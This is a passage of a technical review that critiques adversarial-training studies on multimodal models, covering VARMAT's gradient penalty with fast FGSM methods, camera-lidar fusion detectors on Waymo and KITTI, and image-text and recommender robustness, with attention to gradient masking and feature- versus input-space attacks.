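$$L_{\text{train}} = L(x+\delta) + \beta \sum_m \|g_m\|.$$

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty leaves the feature norm out of the estimate v_m, because a network could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking its features towards zero. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues worried that the features would then carry less information and that the model would overfit to attacks whose size depends on ‖x_m‖.

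This choice also has drawbacks, which the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose the video features have length 50 and a gradient of length 0.2, while the text features have length 5 and a gradient of length 1. Video's v is 10 and text's is 5, so video is twice as vulnerable, but text contributes five times as much to the penalty.

A network can also lower the penalty by making its features larger. If the features grow tenfold and the next layer's weights shrink to a tenth, the predictions stay the same and the gradients fall by 90%. An attack of strength λ does as much damage as before, because the size of its perturbation grows with the features. CRMT's first step has a similar loophole.

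Zhang, Zhao and colleagues are only partly right to argue that the more vulnerable modalities naturally get more attention in training because they contribute more to the sum. Lowering video's gradient norm from 10 to 9 reduces the penalty just as much as lowering audio's from 2 to 1. The larger norm can fall further, but a penalty on the squared norms would favour it much more strongly.

Gradient penalties have been used for longer in networks with one input. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) reported robustness competitive with adversarial training in much less training time. For fusion networks, *Training-Free Robust Multimodal Learning via Sample-Wise Jacobian Regularization* (2022) limits how much a perturbation can change the fused prediction, but does so at inference, without changing the training.

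### Four fast methods of adversarial training

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues combined VARMAT, an addition to existing adversarial training, with four fast methods. Training with PGD is slow because finding each example's perturbation takes several gradient computations. Fast adversarial training replaces PGD with the single-step method FGSM.

This saving brings a risk of catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to make the single-step attack fail but multi-step attacks succeed almost every time. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) trained a small image network with large FGSM perturbations. The network correctly classified 71.0% of clean images and 88.5% of images perturbed with FGSM, but 0% of images perturbed with PGD.

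The four methods try to prevent this in different ways:

- **FGSM-RS** starts each step from a random perturbation. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, found that this delayed the collapse by some 50 epochs but did not prevent it.
- **FGSM-EP**, which Jia, Zhang and colleagues proposed, starts from the perturbation that the same example received in the previous epoch.
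- **FGSM-MEP**, also theirs, starts from a running combination of the example's gradients over all previous epochs.
- **FGSM-PCO** trains on a blend of the old and the new perturbed example. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, give the old example more weight when the model confidently classifies the new one correctly, since that suggests the new perturbation has stopped working.

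### Results on three datasets

All the tests used HighMMT, a transformer that Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *High-Modality Multimodal Transformer*. It turns each modality into a sequence, passes all the sequences through one shared encoder, and lets every pair of modalities exchange information through attention before the final classifier. Because the inputs mix this early, the simple form of the margin bound does not apply.

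CMU-MOSEI has 22,777 clips of people speaking, with video, text and audio, for recognising sentiment. UR-FUNNY has 16,514 clips with the same three inputs, for recognising humour. AVMNIST has 70,000 digits, each with an image and a sound. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained for ten epochs at an attack strength of 0.01, then tested at 0.2 and 0.5. They counted an example as robust only if the model classified it correctly both before and after the attack.

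This table gives robustness in percent under joint PGD at strength 0.5. An undefended model scored 0% on CMU-MOSEI, 5.20% on UR-FUNNY and 0.12% on AVMNIST.

| Dataset and training | FGSM-RS | FGSM-EP | FGSM-MEP | FGSM-PCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI, fast training alone | 55.76 | 63.77 | 63.79 | 61.73 |
| CMU-MOSEI, with VARMAT | 68.49 | 68.58 | 67.46 | 65.58 |
| UR-FUNNY, fast training alone | 40.45 | 49.43 | 46.50 | 41.21 |
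| UR-FUNNY, with VARMAT | 56.43 | 57.18 | 54.25 | 59.55 |
| AVMNIST, fast training alone | 1.78 | 0.35 | 1.22 | 1.17 |
| AVMNIST, with VARMAT | 3.08 | 11.08 | 4.50 | 5.70 |

VARMAT improved every score. The largest gain on CMU-MOSEI, 12.7 points, was over FGSM-RS, the weakest baseline. VARMAT raised the best score among the fast methods by 4.8 points, from 63.79% to 68.58%. At strength 0.2, PGD robustness with FGSM-RS rose by only 3.6 points, from 71.53% to 75.17%.

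VARMAT changed clean accuracy by about one percentage point or less on CMU-MOSEI. It lowered clean accuracy more on AVMNIST, from 67.72% to 62.16% with FGSM-EP and from 68.10% to 66.76% with FGSM-PCO. The FGSM-EP model was the only one to reach 10% accuracy under attack on AVMNIST, but its 11.08% is about what always predicting the same digit would score.

The UR-FUNNY scores should similarly be compared with those of a model that always gives the more common answer. Attacks can't change that model's accuracy, which is at least 50% on a yes-or-no task. The FGSM-PCO model's 59.55% under attack is therefore at most 10 points above this baseline, and its clean accuracy of 63.89% is at most 14 points above it. Accuracy under attack did rise from 41.21%, but a model can achieve much of such a rise by responding less to its inputs.

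#### A possible mismatch in training strength

VARMAT and the baselines were all trained against perturbations of strength 0.01, a fiftieth of the strength in the harder test. But VARMAT also adds a penalty, β‖g_m‖, which to first order is the extra loss from a perturbation of length β, so a larger β amounts to training against larger perturbations. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues chose β from the size of the gradients in an undefended model, using 1,000 for CMU-MOSEI and 50 for the other datasets.

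These values have no connection to the 0.01. Part of VARMAT's advantage could come from training against stronger attacks, which the baselines could also have used. Fast training at strengths of 0.1 or 0.2 without the penalty would show how large that part is.

### Concentrating the defence on the weakest input

When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attacked one modality at a time on CMU-MOSEI, the undefended model was most vulnerable to attacks on video. But Liang, Lyu and colleagues describe predictions on this dataset as dominated by language. If language also dominates the attacked model's predictions, the input it relies on most is not the easiest to attack. Removing one input at a time would test whether the model does rely most on language.

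VARMAT substantially improved robustness to single-input attacks on the highly vulnerable modalities, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that it maintained robustness on the others. This suggests that worst single-source accuracy rose without making text or audio the new weak point. These results are better evidence of this than a joint attack can give, although they come from one dataset and from attacks on features.

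They also tried several alternatives to VARMAT, including two that focus on the weakest input. The scores are again for joint PGD at strength 0.5 on CMU-MOSEI.

| Training | FGSM-RS | FGSM-EP | FGSM-MEP | FGSM-PCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast training alone | 55.76 | 63.77 | 63.79 | 61.73 |
| Perturb only video | 51.88 | 59.96 | 62.76 | 64.98 |
| Shift the budget to vulnerable inputs | 35.54 | 17.51 | 52.14 | 26.60 |
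| Penalise only the most vulnerable input | 62.63 | 66.79 | 65.15 | 63.45 |
| VARMAT (penalise every input) | 68.49 | 68.58 | 67.46 | 65.58 |

With three of the four methods, training only against attacks on video, the undefended model's weakest input, did worse than ordinary fast training, probably because text and audio got no adversarial training. This is consistent with the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), which notes that adversarial training on one channel of a fusion model can reduce robustness on others. With the fourth method, FGSM-PCO, video-only training beat the baseline by more than 3 points and came within a point of VARMAT.

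Penalising only the most vulnerable input worked better, perhaps because that input was chosen again every epoch and all the inputs still received adversarial training. This beat fast training alone with all four methods, but penalising every input at once added another 2 to 6 points.

Using the budget-shifting attack to generate the training examples failed badly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues expected it to conflict with fast methods that reuse old perturbations, because a perturbation made under one epoch's budget may not suit the next epoch's. FGSM-RS normally draws a new random start each time, so this doesn't obviously explain the drop to 35.54% with that method. But their published pseudo-code draws a random start only in the first epoch, so if the experiments followed it, their version of FGSM-RS reused old perturbations too.

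### Features are not inputs

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues perturb features because raw inputs come in different forms. A table of medical records has no natural threshold for a small change, and some datasets supply extracted features instead of raw data. A budget set relative to the features' length works the same way for every input. *Band Together* (2026), which studies attacks on recommender systems, also perturbs the embeddings of pictures and text because this allows finer control. It found that the picture and text gradients can pull an attack in conflicting directions, which VARMAT's simple sum does not account for.

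A real attacker usually controls the sound or the picture and can reach the features only through the encoder. Some feature changes may be impossible to produce with a small change to the input, while others may be very easy because the encoder magnifies certain small changes. VARMAT's penalty covers only the layers after the features, so an encoder can become more sensitive while robustness in feature space improves.

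The rejected penalty, the one that includes the feature norm, shows how far the two kinds of test can diverge. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attacked the raw inputs of models trained with each penalty, at strength 0.1:

| Training on CMU-MOSEI | FGSM-RS | FGSM-EP | FGSM-MEP | FGSM-PCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With feature norm, features attacked (0.5) | 75.83 | 74.52 | 74.31 | 72.80 |
| With feature norm, inputs attacked (0.1) | 7.15 | 29.51 | 13.74 | 2.76 |
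| VARMAT, features attacked (0.5) | 68.49 | 68.58 | 67.46 | 65.58 |
| VARMAT, inputs attacked (0.1) | 9.58 | 50.03 | 39.33 | 53.67 |

Under feature-space attacks, the rejected penalty appears more robust than VARMAT with every method, and the model trained with it scores close to its clean accuracy. Attacking the inputs instead removes most of that robustness. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to the constraint on the feature attack, and they were right to reject the penalty.

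But the same test casts doubt on one of the paper's own results, the largest gain on CMU-MOSEI, which came from VARMAT with FGSM-RS. That combination scored 9.58%, only 2.4 points more than the rejected version. VARMAT with FGSM-PCO had the lowest VARMAT score when the attack was on features and the highest when it was on inputs, so feature-space scores are evidently a poor guide to how these models compare under input attacks.

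Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also report no input-test scores for the two most important comparisons, fast training alone and an undefended network. Without them, VARMAT's 53.67% with FGSM-PCO could be a large improvement or none at all. They acknowledge that some of the perturbed inputs may lie outside the range of real data, so the low scores may overstate what an attacker could do.

The gap between features and inputs is especially wide for text. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) trained a text classifier with PGD on its word embeddings. This raised accuracy by only 2 to 6 points under four attacks that alter words or characters.

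### Could the penalty be hiding the gradient?

Even in feature space, gradient masking could keep PGD from finding perturbations that exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

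A gradient penalty is an obvious possible cause of gradient masking because it directly reduces the gradients that the attack uses. VARMAT applies its penalty at the clean features, so it can flatten the loss there but leave it steep a little further away, beyond the small perturbations used in training.

The model can also lower its loss gradient by becoming more confident. Suppose the right answer in a two-class example leads by a score of 2, and an attack can reduce that lead by 4 per unit of perturbation. The loss gradient has length 4/(1 + e²) = 0.48, and a perturbation of 0.5 erases the lead. If the network triples all its scores, the lead is 6 and falls by 12 per unit, so a perturbation of 0.5 still erases it. But the length of the loss gradient drops to 12/(1 + e⁶) = 0.03, a sixteenth of what it was. The penalty discourages this on examples that the model gets wrong, because tripling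 the scores makes their gradients steeper.

PGD can still work with small gradients if it uses only their direction, at least until they become so small that the computer rounds them to zero. Other attacks fail more easily. Raina, Tan and colleagues changed only the scale of a text classifier's scores, which left all its predictions the same. Its accuracy under one word-substitution attack rose from 20.42% to 59.29%, but most of the apparent robustness vanished when the attacker corrected the scale.

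There is good evidence, however, that gradient penalties can make a model truly robust. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained an image transformer with a gradient penalty and no adversarial examples. Under AutoAttack, a demanding set of attacks, its accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, was 51.58%, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training and 0% for a model trained with neither. The result depended on smooth activation functions. With ReLU, whose slope changes abruptly, a convolutional network lost much of its clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness. HighMMT consists largely of transformer blocks, which often use smooth activations, so the result is somewhat encouraging for VARMAT.

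Gomes's results for a related penalty are less encouraging but don't point to severe masking. The most strongly penalised network scored 13.0% under PGD and 10.0% under AutoAttack. The network had little robustness, and PGD overstated it only slightly.

#### What VARMAT's tests can rule out

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients. Two are absent from VARMAT's results, where PGD does more damage than single-step attacks and larger perturbations do more damage than smaller ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report no tests for the other three, which are that gradient-free attacks beat gradient-based ones, that random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks don't, and that unlimited perturbations fail to bring accuracy to zero. Even passing all five tests would not prove that the gradients aren't masked, since *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test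 Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) gives a counterexample.

Their version of PGD is also weak. It takes ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so it can reach the edge of the allowed region only if every step points the same way. Gomes's PGD took 25 steps of the same relative size, and Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps. With VARMAT and FGSM-RS, PGD lowered robustness by only 1.3 points more than a single step did. That could mean the loss is nearly linear, or that PGD didn't move far enough to exploit its curvature.

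AutoAttack would be a stronger test. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced it. It combines two improved versions of PGD, an attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. VARMAT's evaluation uses that paper's rule for counting robust examples but doesn't run the attacks. Jia, Zhang and colleagues ran them on FGSM-MEP, and accuracy on small photographs was 54.17% under 50-step PGD but 49.00% under AutoAttack. The difference was much larger for one published defence that Gomes tested, which scored 73.5% under PGD and 39.0% under AutoAttack.

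Square Attack, which uses no gradients, is worth running separately. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes ordinary differentiable networks that withstood PGD and AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks because their gradients were masked, while gradient-free attacks could still succeed. VARMAT could therefore also mask gradients, even though it has no component designed to break them.

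### Tests that would settle the doubt

The most useful missing experiment, and one of the simplest, is to run the existing input-space attack on the four fast methods without VARMAT. Scores well below VARMAT's would show that the penalty protects against more than changes to features, while similar scores would mean that the gains in feature space are weak evidence of protection against real attacks. The attacks should stay within the range of real data and, for text, replace words.

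To check for masking, a tester could run PGD for a few hundred larger steps from several random starts, attacking the difference between class scores instead of the cross-entropy loss. Without masking, Square Attack should then do no better than PGD, and accuracy should fall to zero as the budget grows, unless the model always gives the same answer.

Finally, each attack should target video, text and audio separately, on every dataset and with the same budgets for every model. If VARMAT's worst result across the three inputs were better than that of baselines trained at a comparable strength, this would show that it protects the weakest input.

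## Camera and lidar: adversarial training on one sensor at a time

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained detectors that combine a car's camera and lidar against attacks on one sensor at a time, an obvious defence when one sensor is easier to attack than the other. This usually made the detector easier to attack through the other sensor, and sometimes through the same sensor too. Training against attacks on both sensors helped more, but the gains were small and uneven.

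### The detectors and the attacks

The detectors drew boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists in the camera image. Most were versions of YOLOv4, a standard image detector. To add lidar data, the researchers projected the laser points onto the image and assigned each pixel the depth of the nearest projected point. A second map recorded each pixel's distance from that point.

The early-fusion detector stacks these two maps on the image's three colour channels and processes all five together from the first layer. The late-fusion detector has a separate feature extractor for each sensor and combines the features shortly before it predicts the boxes. The researchers trained the Waymo models from scratch because weights pretrained on an image dataset might have biased them towards the camera.

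Scores are mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. On clean data from Waymo's self-driving cars, early fusion scored 0.361, late fusion 0.350, the camera alone 0.322 and lidar depth alone 0.238.

The attacks used PGD with a separate ℓ∞ budget for each sensor. The attacker could change each colour value in the camera image by up to ε and move each lidar point by up to γ metres along each axis. An attack covered either the whole input or only the areas inside the boxes around cars. The restricted version roughly approximates a physical attack, such as putting a sticker on a car, which can't change background like the sky.

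Before adversarial training, the fusion detectors withstood attacks on one sensor better than a detector that had only that sensor. Early fusion was also much more robust than late fusion to attacks on the whole image, but the two were about equally robust to the other attacks.

For adversarial training, the researchers used FGSM-RS, one of the fast methods from the previous section, with ε = 2 and γ = 0.3 metres. They tested on only 202 Waymo frames, the first of each validation sequence, and report no repeated training runs, so a difference like the 0.011 between early and late fusion could be due to chance. They show accuracy under attack only as curves, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size.

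### Defending one sensor

The table compares adversarially trained detectors with ordinary ones on Waymo. Both the training attacks and the test attacks cover the whole input.

| Training attacks | Accuracy under image attacks | Accuracy under lidar attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Early fusion worse, except at very large ε; late fusion better | Much worse |
| Lidar | Usually worse | Early fusion clearly better |
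| Both | Early fusion slightly better; late fusion worse | Better |

Wang, Wu and colleagues call the damage to the other sensor a cross-channel externality. Training on whole-image attacks caused the most damage and also cut early fusion's clean score from 0.361 to 0.200. Training on whole-lidar attacks reduced clean performance less, leaving scores of 0.301 for early fusion and 0.295 for late fusion.

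Restricting the training attacks to car boxes reduced the side effects. After training on restricted lidar attacks, early fusion kept a clean score of 0.338 and late fusion 0.331. The late-fusion detector stayed about as robust to image attacks as before, which was the only case with no externality. Restricted lidar training still made early fusion clearly more robust to whole-lidar attacks, but restricted image training protected little against either kind of image attack. The ordinary detectors did better against lidar attacks inside car boxes than every adversarially trained one.

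With early fusion, image training lowered accuracy under attacks on either sensor, so worst single-source accuracy also fell, except perhaps at very large ε. Lidar training shifted vulnerability from lidar to the camera, which was already the weaker sensor, since lidar attacks had done little damage to the Waymo fusion detectors before training. With late fusion, image training raised accuracy under whole-image attacks but lowered it under lidar attacks, so the net effect on worst single-source accuracy depends on the attack budgets.

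### Did the detector shift its reliance?

One explanation is that a network trained against image attacks learns to rely on lidar instead. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, give a linear model in which this has to happen. Each sensor supplies some information of its own, z₁ for the camera and z₂ for lidar, and both supply the same shared information z₃. The classifier's score is

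$$f = \underbrace{\beta_1^\top z_1 + g_1^\top z_3}_{\text{camera}} + \underbrace{\beta_2^\top z_2 + g_2^\top z_3}_{\text{lidar}}, \qquad g_1 + g_2 = \beta_3.$$

Training can split the shared weight β₃ between the camera (g₁) and lidar (g₂) in different ways, and every split gives the same predictions on clean data. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε on the camera lowers the right class's score by ε(‖β₁‖₁ + ‖g₁‖₁), where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. An attack of the same size on lidar lowers it by ε(‖β₂‖₁ + ‖g₂‖₁).

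Suppose β₁ and β₂ are both 1 and β₃ is 4. If the shared weight is split evenly between the sensors, an attack on either one does 3ε of damage. Training only against camera attacks moves all the shared weight to lidar, so a camera attack then does ε of damage and a lidar attack does 5ε. Clean accuracy doesn't change, but the worst single-sensor attack does two-thirds more damage than before.

Some of the results fit this account. Wang, Wu and colleagues also tested AVOD, a two-stage detector, on KITTI, another driving dataset. Training on either sensor made AVOD slightly more robust to attacks on that sensor and less robust to attacks on the other. On Waymo, the late-fusion model showed the same pattern after whole-image training, as did the early-fusion model after whole-lidar training.

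After whole-image training, the early-fusion detector did not behave like the linear model. In the linear model, training against camera attacks always makes the camera safer, but this detector became easier to attack through the camera as well. It also scored 0.200 on clean data, below the 0.238 of the lidar-only detector. A network that had simply switched to lidar should have scored at least 0.238, so something else must have gone wrong, even if the detector also came to rely more on lidar.

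The study did not run removal tests before and after adversarial training, which would help here. The closest evidence is that early fusion was extremely robust to lidar attacks on KITTI, which the researchers take as a sign that it made little use of lidar. That is plausible, but a detector could also be robust because it relies on depth that is hard to disturb.

### Lost clean accuracy

Another, much simpler explanation is that an adversarially trained detector starts from a lower clean score, so its score under attack can be lower even if the attack does less damage. Suppose a lidar attack lowers the ordinary detector from 0.361 to 0.311 and the image-trained one from 0.200 to 0.180. The image-trained detector scores lower under attack, but it loses only 10% of its clean score, while the ordinary detector loses 14%.

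On Waymo, the damage to the other sensor does increase with the loss in clean performance. The damage was dramatic after whole-image training, which had the largest clean loss the researchers report, and absent for late fusion after restricted lidar training, which had a clean loss of only 0.019.

KITTI is a useful check on image training, which cost early fusion much less clean accuracy there. These are the clean mAP scores:

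| Training attacks | Camera only | Lidar only | Early fusion | Late fusion | AVOD (cars only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.441 | 0.323 | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.744 |
| Whole image | 0.346 | – | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.685 |
| Image, car boxes | 0.380 | – | 0.441 | 0.422 | 0.709 |
| Whole lidar | – | 0.259 | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.653 |
| Lidar, car boxes | – | 0.274 | 0.412 | 0.417 | 0.699 |
| Both, whole | – | – | 0.424 | 0.405 | 0.672 |
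| Both, car boxes | – | – | 0.446 | 0.428 | 0.713 |

Whole-image training lowered early fusion's clean score by 14% on KITTI, compared with 45% on Waymo. But Wang, Wu and colleagues report mostly the same conclusions on both datasets, including the externality, so lost clean accuracy probably explains only part of the damage from image training. Lidar training did not generally reduce clean scores less on KITTI than on Waymo, so this comparison can't separate the two effects for lidar. The comparison is also rough, since the KITTI test used just 118 inputs and the YOLO models started from their Waymo weights.

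The KITTI scores also weaken the paper's suggestion that the harm whole-image training does to clean accuracy is specific to fusion. The researchers based this suggestion on Waymo, where the training seemed to harm the camera-only detector no more than the fusion detectors. On KITTI, the camera-only detector lost 0.095, more than early fusion (0.067) or late fusion (0.047).

### Overfitting, or training that failed?

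Wang, Wu and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the detectors overfitted to an unrealistically strong attack and their predictions became too cautious. One of their figures shows a late-fusion detector, trained on whole-image attacks, drawing a huge box around a car in a clean image. The box contains the car, but it would be of little use for planning because it doesn't show where the car ends.

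The benefits of restricted training partly support this view. Detectors trained on whole-image attacks were much less robust to attacks inside car boxes than detectors trained on attacks inside the boxes, and they had little advantage even against whole-image attacks.

These results look more like training that failed to find a good solution than overfitting to the attack. Overfitting should at least help against the kind of attack used in training, but early fusion became less robust to that kind of attack at all but the largest budgets. When the researchers trained on both sensors, training with attacks inside car boxes almost always produced a better detector than training with attacks on the whole input, even when the test attacks covered the whole input.

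FGSM-RS is one possible cause, because single-step training risks catastrophic overfitting. The evidence is mixed. Training for longer brought no improvement, but the camera-only detector did become more robust to whole-image PGD for ε up to about 5, so the method can work on this task. Repeating the experiment with PGD training would show whether the choice of method matters.

Gradient masking in the ordinary detectors could also have made adversarial training look worse by comparison. That seems unlikely for the camera, because PGD damaged the fusion detectors more than image perturbations computed on a different detector did. Image training clearly improved robustness to these transferred perturbations, but not to PGD. However, the transferred perturbations came from a camera-only detector that had also been adversarially trained, and they may have transferred less well.

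### Training on both sensors

Joint training perturbs the image and the lidar points at the same time. On AVOD, it made the model about as robust to lidar attacks as lidar-only training did, and far more robust to image attacks, so it removed much of the externality.

Joint training was less reliable with YOLO on Waymo. The early-fusion detector was somewhat more robust than its ordinary version to whole-image and whole-lidar attacks. The late-fusion detector was worse than its ordinary version under both kinds of image attack, and every jointly trained detector did worse than its ordinary version against lidar attacks inside car boxes.

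Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute the idea of joint training to Kim and Ghosh, but Kim and Ghosh mainly propose perturbing one sensor at a time, computing the loss for each, and training on whichever loss is larger. They treat perturbing both sensors together as the standard method to improve on. They compared the two methods on AVOD with heavy Gaussian noise, using 3,769 KITTI frames. The scores below are average precision in percent for 3D car detection at moderate difficulty.

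| Training | Clean | Lower score with one noisy sensor | Difference between sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.7 | 41.8 | 22.4 |
| Noise on both sensors at once | 66.7 | 52.7 | 12.7 |
| Noise on each sensor, larger loss | 67.1 | 62.1 | 3.4 |
| Noise on alternating sensors | 67.6 | 57.6 | 8.7 |

The middle column shows worst single-source accuracy under noise. Training on the larger loss raised it by 20 points, but the clean score fell by more than 5 points with the standard fusion layer shown here. With a fusion layer that mixes features selectively, the advantage over training with noise on both sensors shrank to about 2 points, and it reversed on easy cars.

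In an appendix on adversarial attacks, Kim and Ghosh conclude that ordinary joint training protects just as well against single-sensor attacks, provided that neither sensor's own information dominates, but their proof doesn't establish this. In the example above, an attack on both sensors does 6ε of damage whether the shared weight is split evenly or placed entirely on lidar, so joint training doesn't favor either arrangement. The worst single-sensor attack, however, does 3ε of damage with the even split and 5ε with all the shared weight on lidar. Training on the larger of the two single-sensor losses would lead to the even split.

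So the weak results of joint training on Waymo don't rule out a better method. The natural next step, which was not tried in either paper, is to replace the noise with PGD attacks and train on whichever sensor's attack does more damage.

### Training against a physical object

Adversarial training worked much better in a study with a more realistic attacker. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) designed an object to sit on a car's roof. They optimised its shape and texture in simulation and rendered it consistently into both the image and the lidar scan. The same object had to work for every car in the dataset. An attack succeeded if the detector missed the car or detected something that wasn't there.

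On a large private dataset, the object succeeded 49.8% of the time. When it was optimised through only the image branch, it succeeded 49.6% of the time, compared with 15.3% through only the lidar branch. Attacks on a lidar-only detector succeeded 32.6% of the time. Adding a camera so gave some protection against lidar attacks, but made the detector easier to fool for an attacker who could affect both sensors. This is compatible with the Waymo results, where fusion helped against attacks confined to one sensor.

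Adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from 49.8% to 15.0% and lowered average precision on clean data from 84.6% by about half a point. Most of the improvement came from detecting cars that the object had previously hidden. False detections far from the object were harder to prevent, because they arise partly from errors in matching pixels to laser points.

These results strengthen the case for training on attacks that resemble what an attacker can do, but they don't prove it, because a single object that must work everywhere is also a weaker attack than a new perturbation for every frame. Tu and colleagues warn that the protection may not extend to other attacks. They also don't report attacks through each branch after training, so it is unknown whether the camera remained the weak point.

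### Evidence since 2025

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated or contradicted the cross-sensor experiment on camera and lidar. The 2026 survey *Safety in Embodied AI* lists that experiment as the only example of adversarial training for sensor fusion, so the survey's warning about cross-channel effects, mentioned in the previous section, doesn't independently support the finding. The video-only training in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* is a partial parallel, but its scores are for joint attacks, so they can't show which input became weaker.

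A robotics result suggests that defending the camera neither improves nor weakens robustness to other kinds of disturbance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, tested a defence that edits distracting regions out of a robot's camera images. It raised success by 4.0 points on average under visual disturbances and by 0.0 under other kinds. But this defence works at run time and leaves the robot's network unchanged, so it could not have changed how much the network relies on each input.

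Newer work on driving mostly measures which sensor is weak and doesn't try to correct the weakness through training. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed one sensor at a time in five camera-radar systems, using blur, lens distortion and other methods. Camera disturbances did far more damage than radar ones. The researchers attribute this to the systems' heavy reliance on camera features and to the filtering they apply to radar. They recommend attack-aware training and checks for disagreement between sensors. Training such systems only on camera attacks, though tempting, is the kind of training that backfired on Waymo.

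*SB-BEVFusion* (2026) trains a camera-lidar detector with both sensors and with each one alone, so that it still works when one is missing. This might discourage the detector from relying too heavily on one sensor, but a missing sensor is a milder problem than one that an attacker controls.

The weaker sensor also varies between detectors. *AdvMTO* (2026) presents adversarial objects that affect both camera and lidar, and tests them by giving a detector the altered data from one sensor at a time. Altered lidar data was better than altered camera images at hiding the object from the detector BEVFusion, while the reverse was true for DeepInteraction. Lidar is not a safe fallback either. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, found that recent lidar-only detectors are as vulnerable to attack as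 older ones, even though they are more accurate on clean data.

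## Image and text: the input relied on and the input easiest to attack

Studies of image-text models also suggest that the input a model relies on most does not reliably indicate which input needs defending, although few studies measured both reliance and vulnerability on the same model.

Yang and colleagues applied CRMT, their two-step training method, to Food101, a dataset of food pictures with accompanying text. They encoded the pictures with ViT and the text with BERT, both transformers, and concatenated the features. The table gives accuracy in percent.

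| Test | Joint training | CRMT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.18 | 82.57 |
| Image missing | 78.31 | 77.79 |
| PGD on image | 72.81 | 73.13 |
| Text missing | 4.97 | 7.59 |

The jointly trained model hardly uses the picture, since removing it lowers accuracy by only 3.9 points, but attacking the picture lowers accuracy by 9.4 points. The model therefore gets at least 5.5% of the test examples right without a picture but wrong with an attacked one.

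CRMT barely changed the imbalance. On Kinetics-Sounds it had more than doubled accuracy without the preferred input, but here the gain was only 2.6 points. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the huge difference in performance between text and image. Food images can still be useful, since the food classifier that Kwon and colleagues tested relied mainly on the image. CRMT also didn't make the image attack less effective, as the attack still lowered accuracy by 9.4 points.

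Yang and colleagues ran gradient attacks only on the image, so the comparison is one-sided and the worst single-source accuracy is unknown. An attacker who could blank out the text would do far more damage than the image attack did, and in that case the input the model relies on more would also be the more vulnerable one. It is unknown how much damage an attacker could do by changing two or three words.

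### Recommenders: equal scores, unequal damage

Product recommenders rank items for each user by a score that can depend partly on the product's picture and partly on its description. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Recommendation via Modality Balancing*, Shang, Gao and colleagues (2023) attacked five such models on two sets of Amazon reviews. Baby has 19,445 users and 7,050 items, and Clothing has 39,387 users and 23,033 items.

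Let $y_{ui}$ be user u's score for an item i that the user chose, and $y_{uj}$ the score for an item j that the user didn't choose. The models train on the loss

$$L_{\text{BPR}} = -\sum_{(u,i,j)} \ln \sigma(y_{ui} - y_{uj}),$$

where σ is the logistic function, so training pushes chosen items above the others. The attacker raises the same loss on the test data with one step along the gradient:

$$\Delta_m = \epsilon_m \frac{\Gamma_m}{\|\Gamma_m\|_2}, \qquad \Gamma_m = \frac{\partial L_{\text{BPR}}}{\partial \Delta_m}.$$

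The attack perturbs both modalities at once, with a budget $\epsilon_m$ of 5% of the length of modality m's features. It changes the features that other networks extracted from the pictures and descriptions, not the pictures and words themselves, so it has the same weakness as the feature attacks used to test VARMAT.

In one example from Baby, the model GRCN gave a chosen item a visual score of 2.299 and a text score of 2.227, so the two inputs contributed almost equally. Under attack, the visual score fell to 0.145 and the text score only to 1.590. The clean scores gave no indication that the visual input was so much more vulnerable.

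The averages are less extreme. This table shows GRCN's score margins on Baby, which measure how far chosen items score above the others. The last two rows cover the defence described below.

| Model and test | Visual | Text | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, clean | 0.772 | 0.656 | 0.912 |
| Undefended, attacked | 0.190 | 0.375 | 0.530 |
| With balancing, clean | 0.106 | 0.135 | 0.358 |
| With balancing, attacked | 0.023 | 0.089 | 0.190 |

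The attack removed 75% of the undefended model's visual margin and 43% of its text margin. The visual margin lost 0.582, more than the 0.375 that remained in the text margin, so text could not make up for the loss. Shang and colleagues call this mismatch "modality imbalance", a term that usually refers to undertrained encoders. Image-only and text-only versions of GRCN performed almost equally well on clean data.

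#### Making the sturdier input cover the loss

Their defence, modality balancing, strengthens the input that is harder to disturb. Gradient Blending and the first step of CRMT instead help the input the network has learned less from, whether or not it is easy to disturb.

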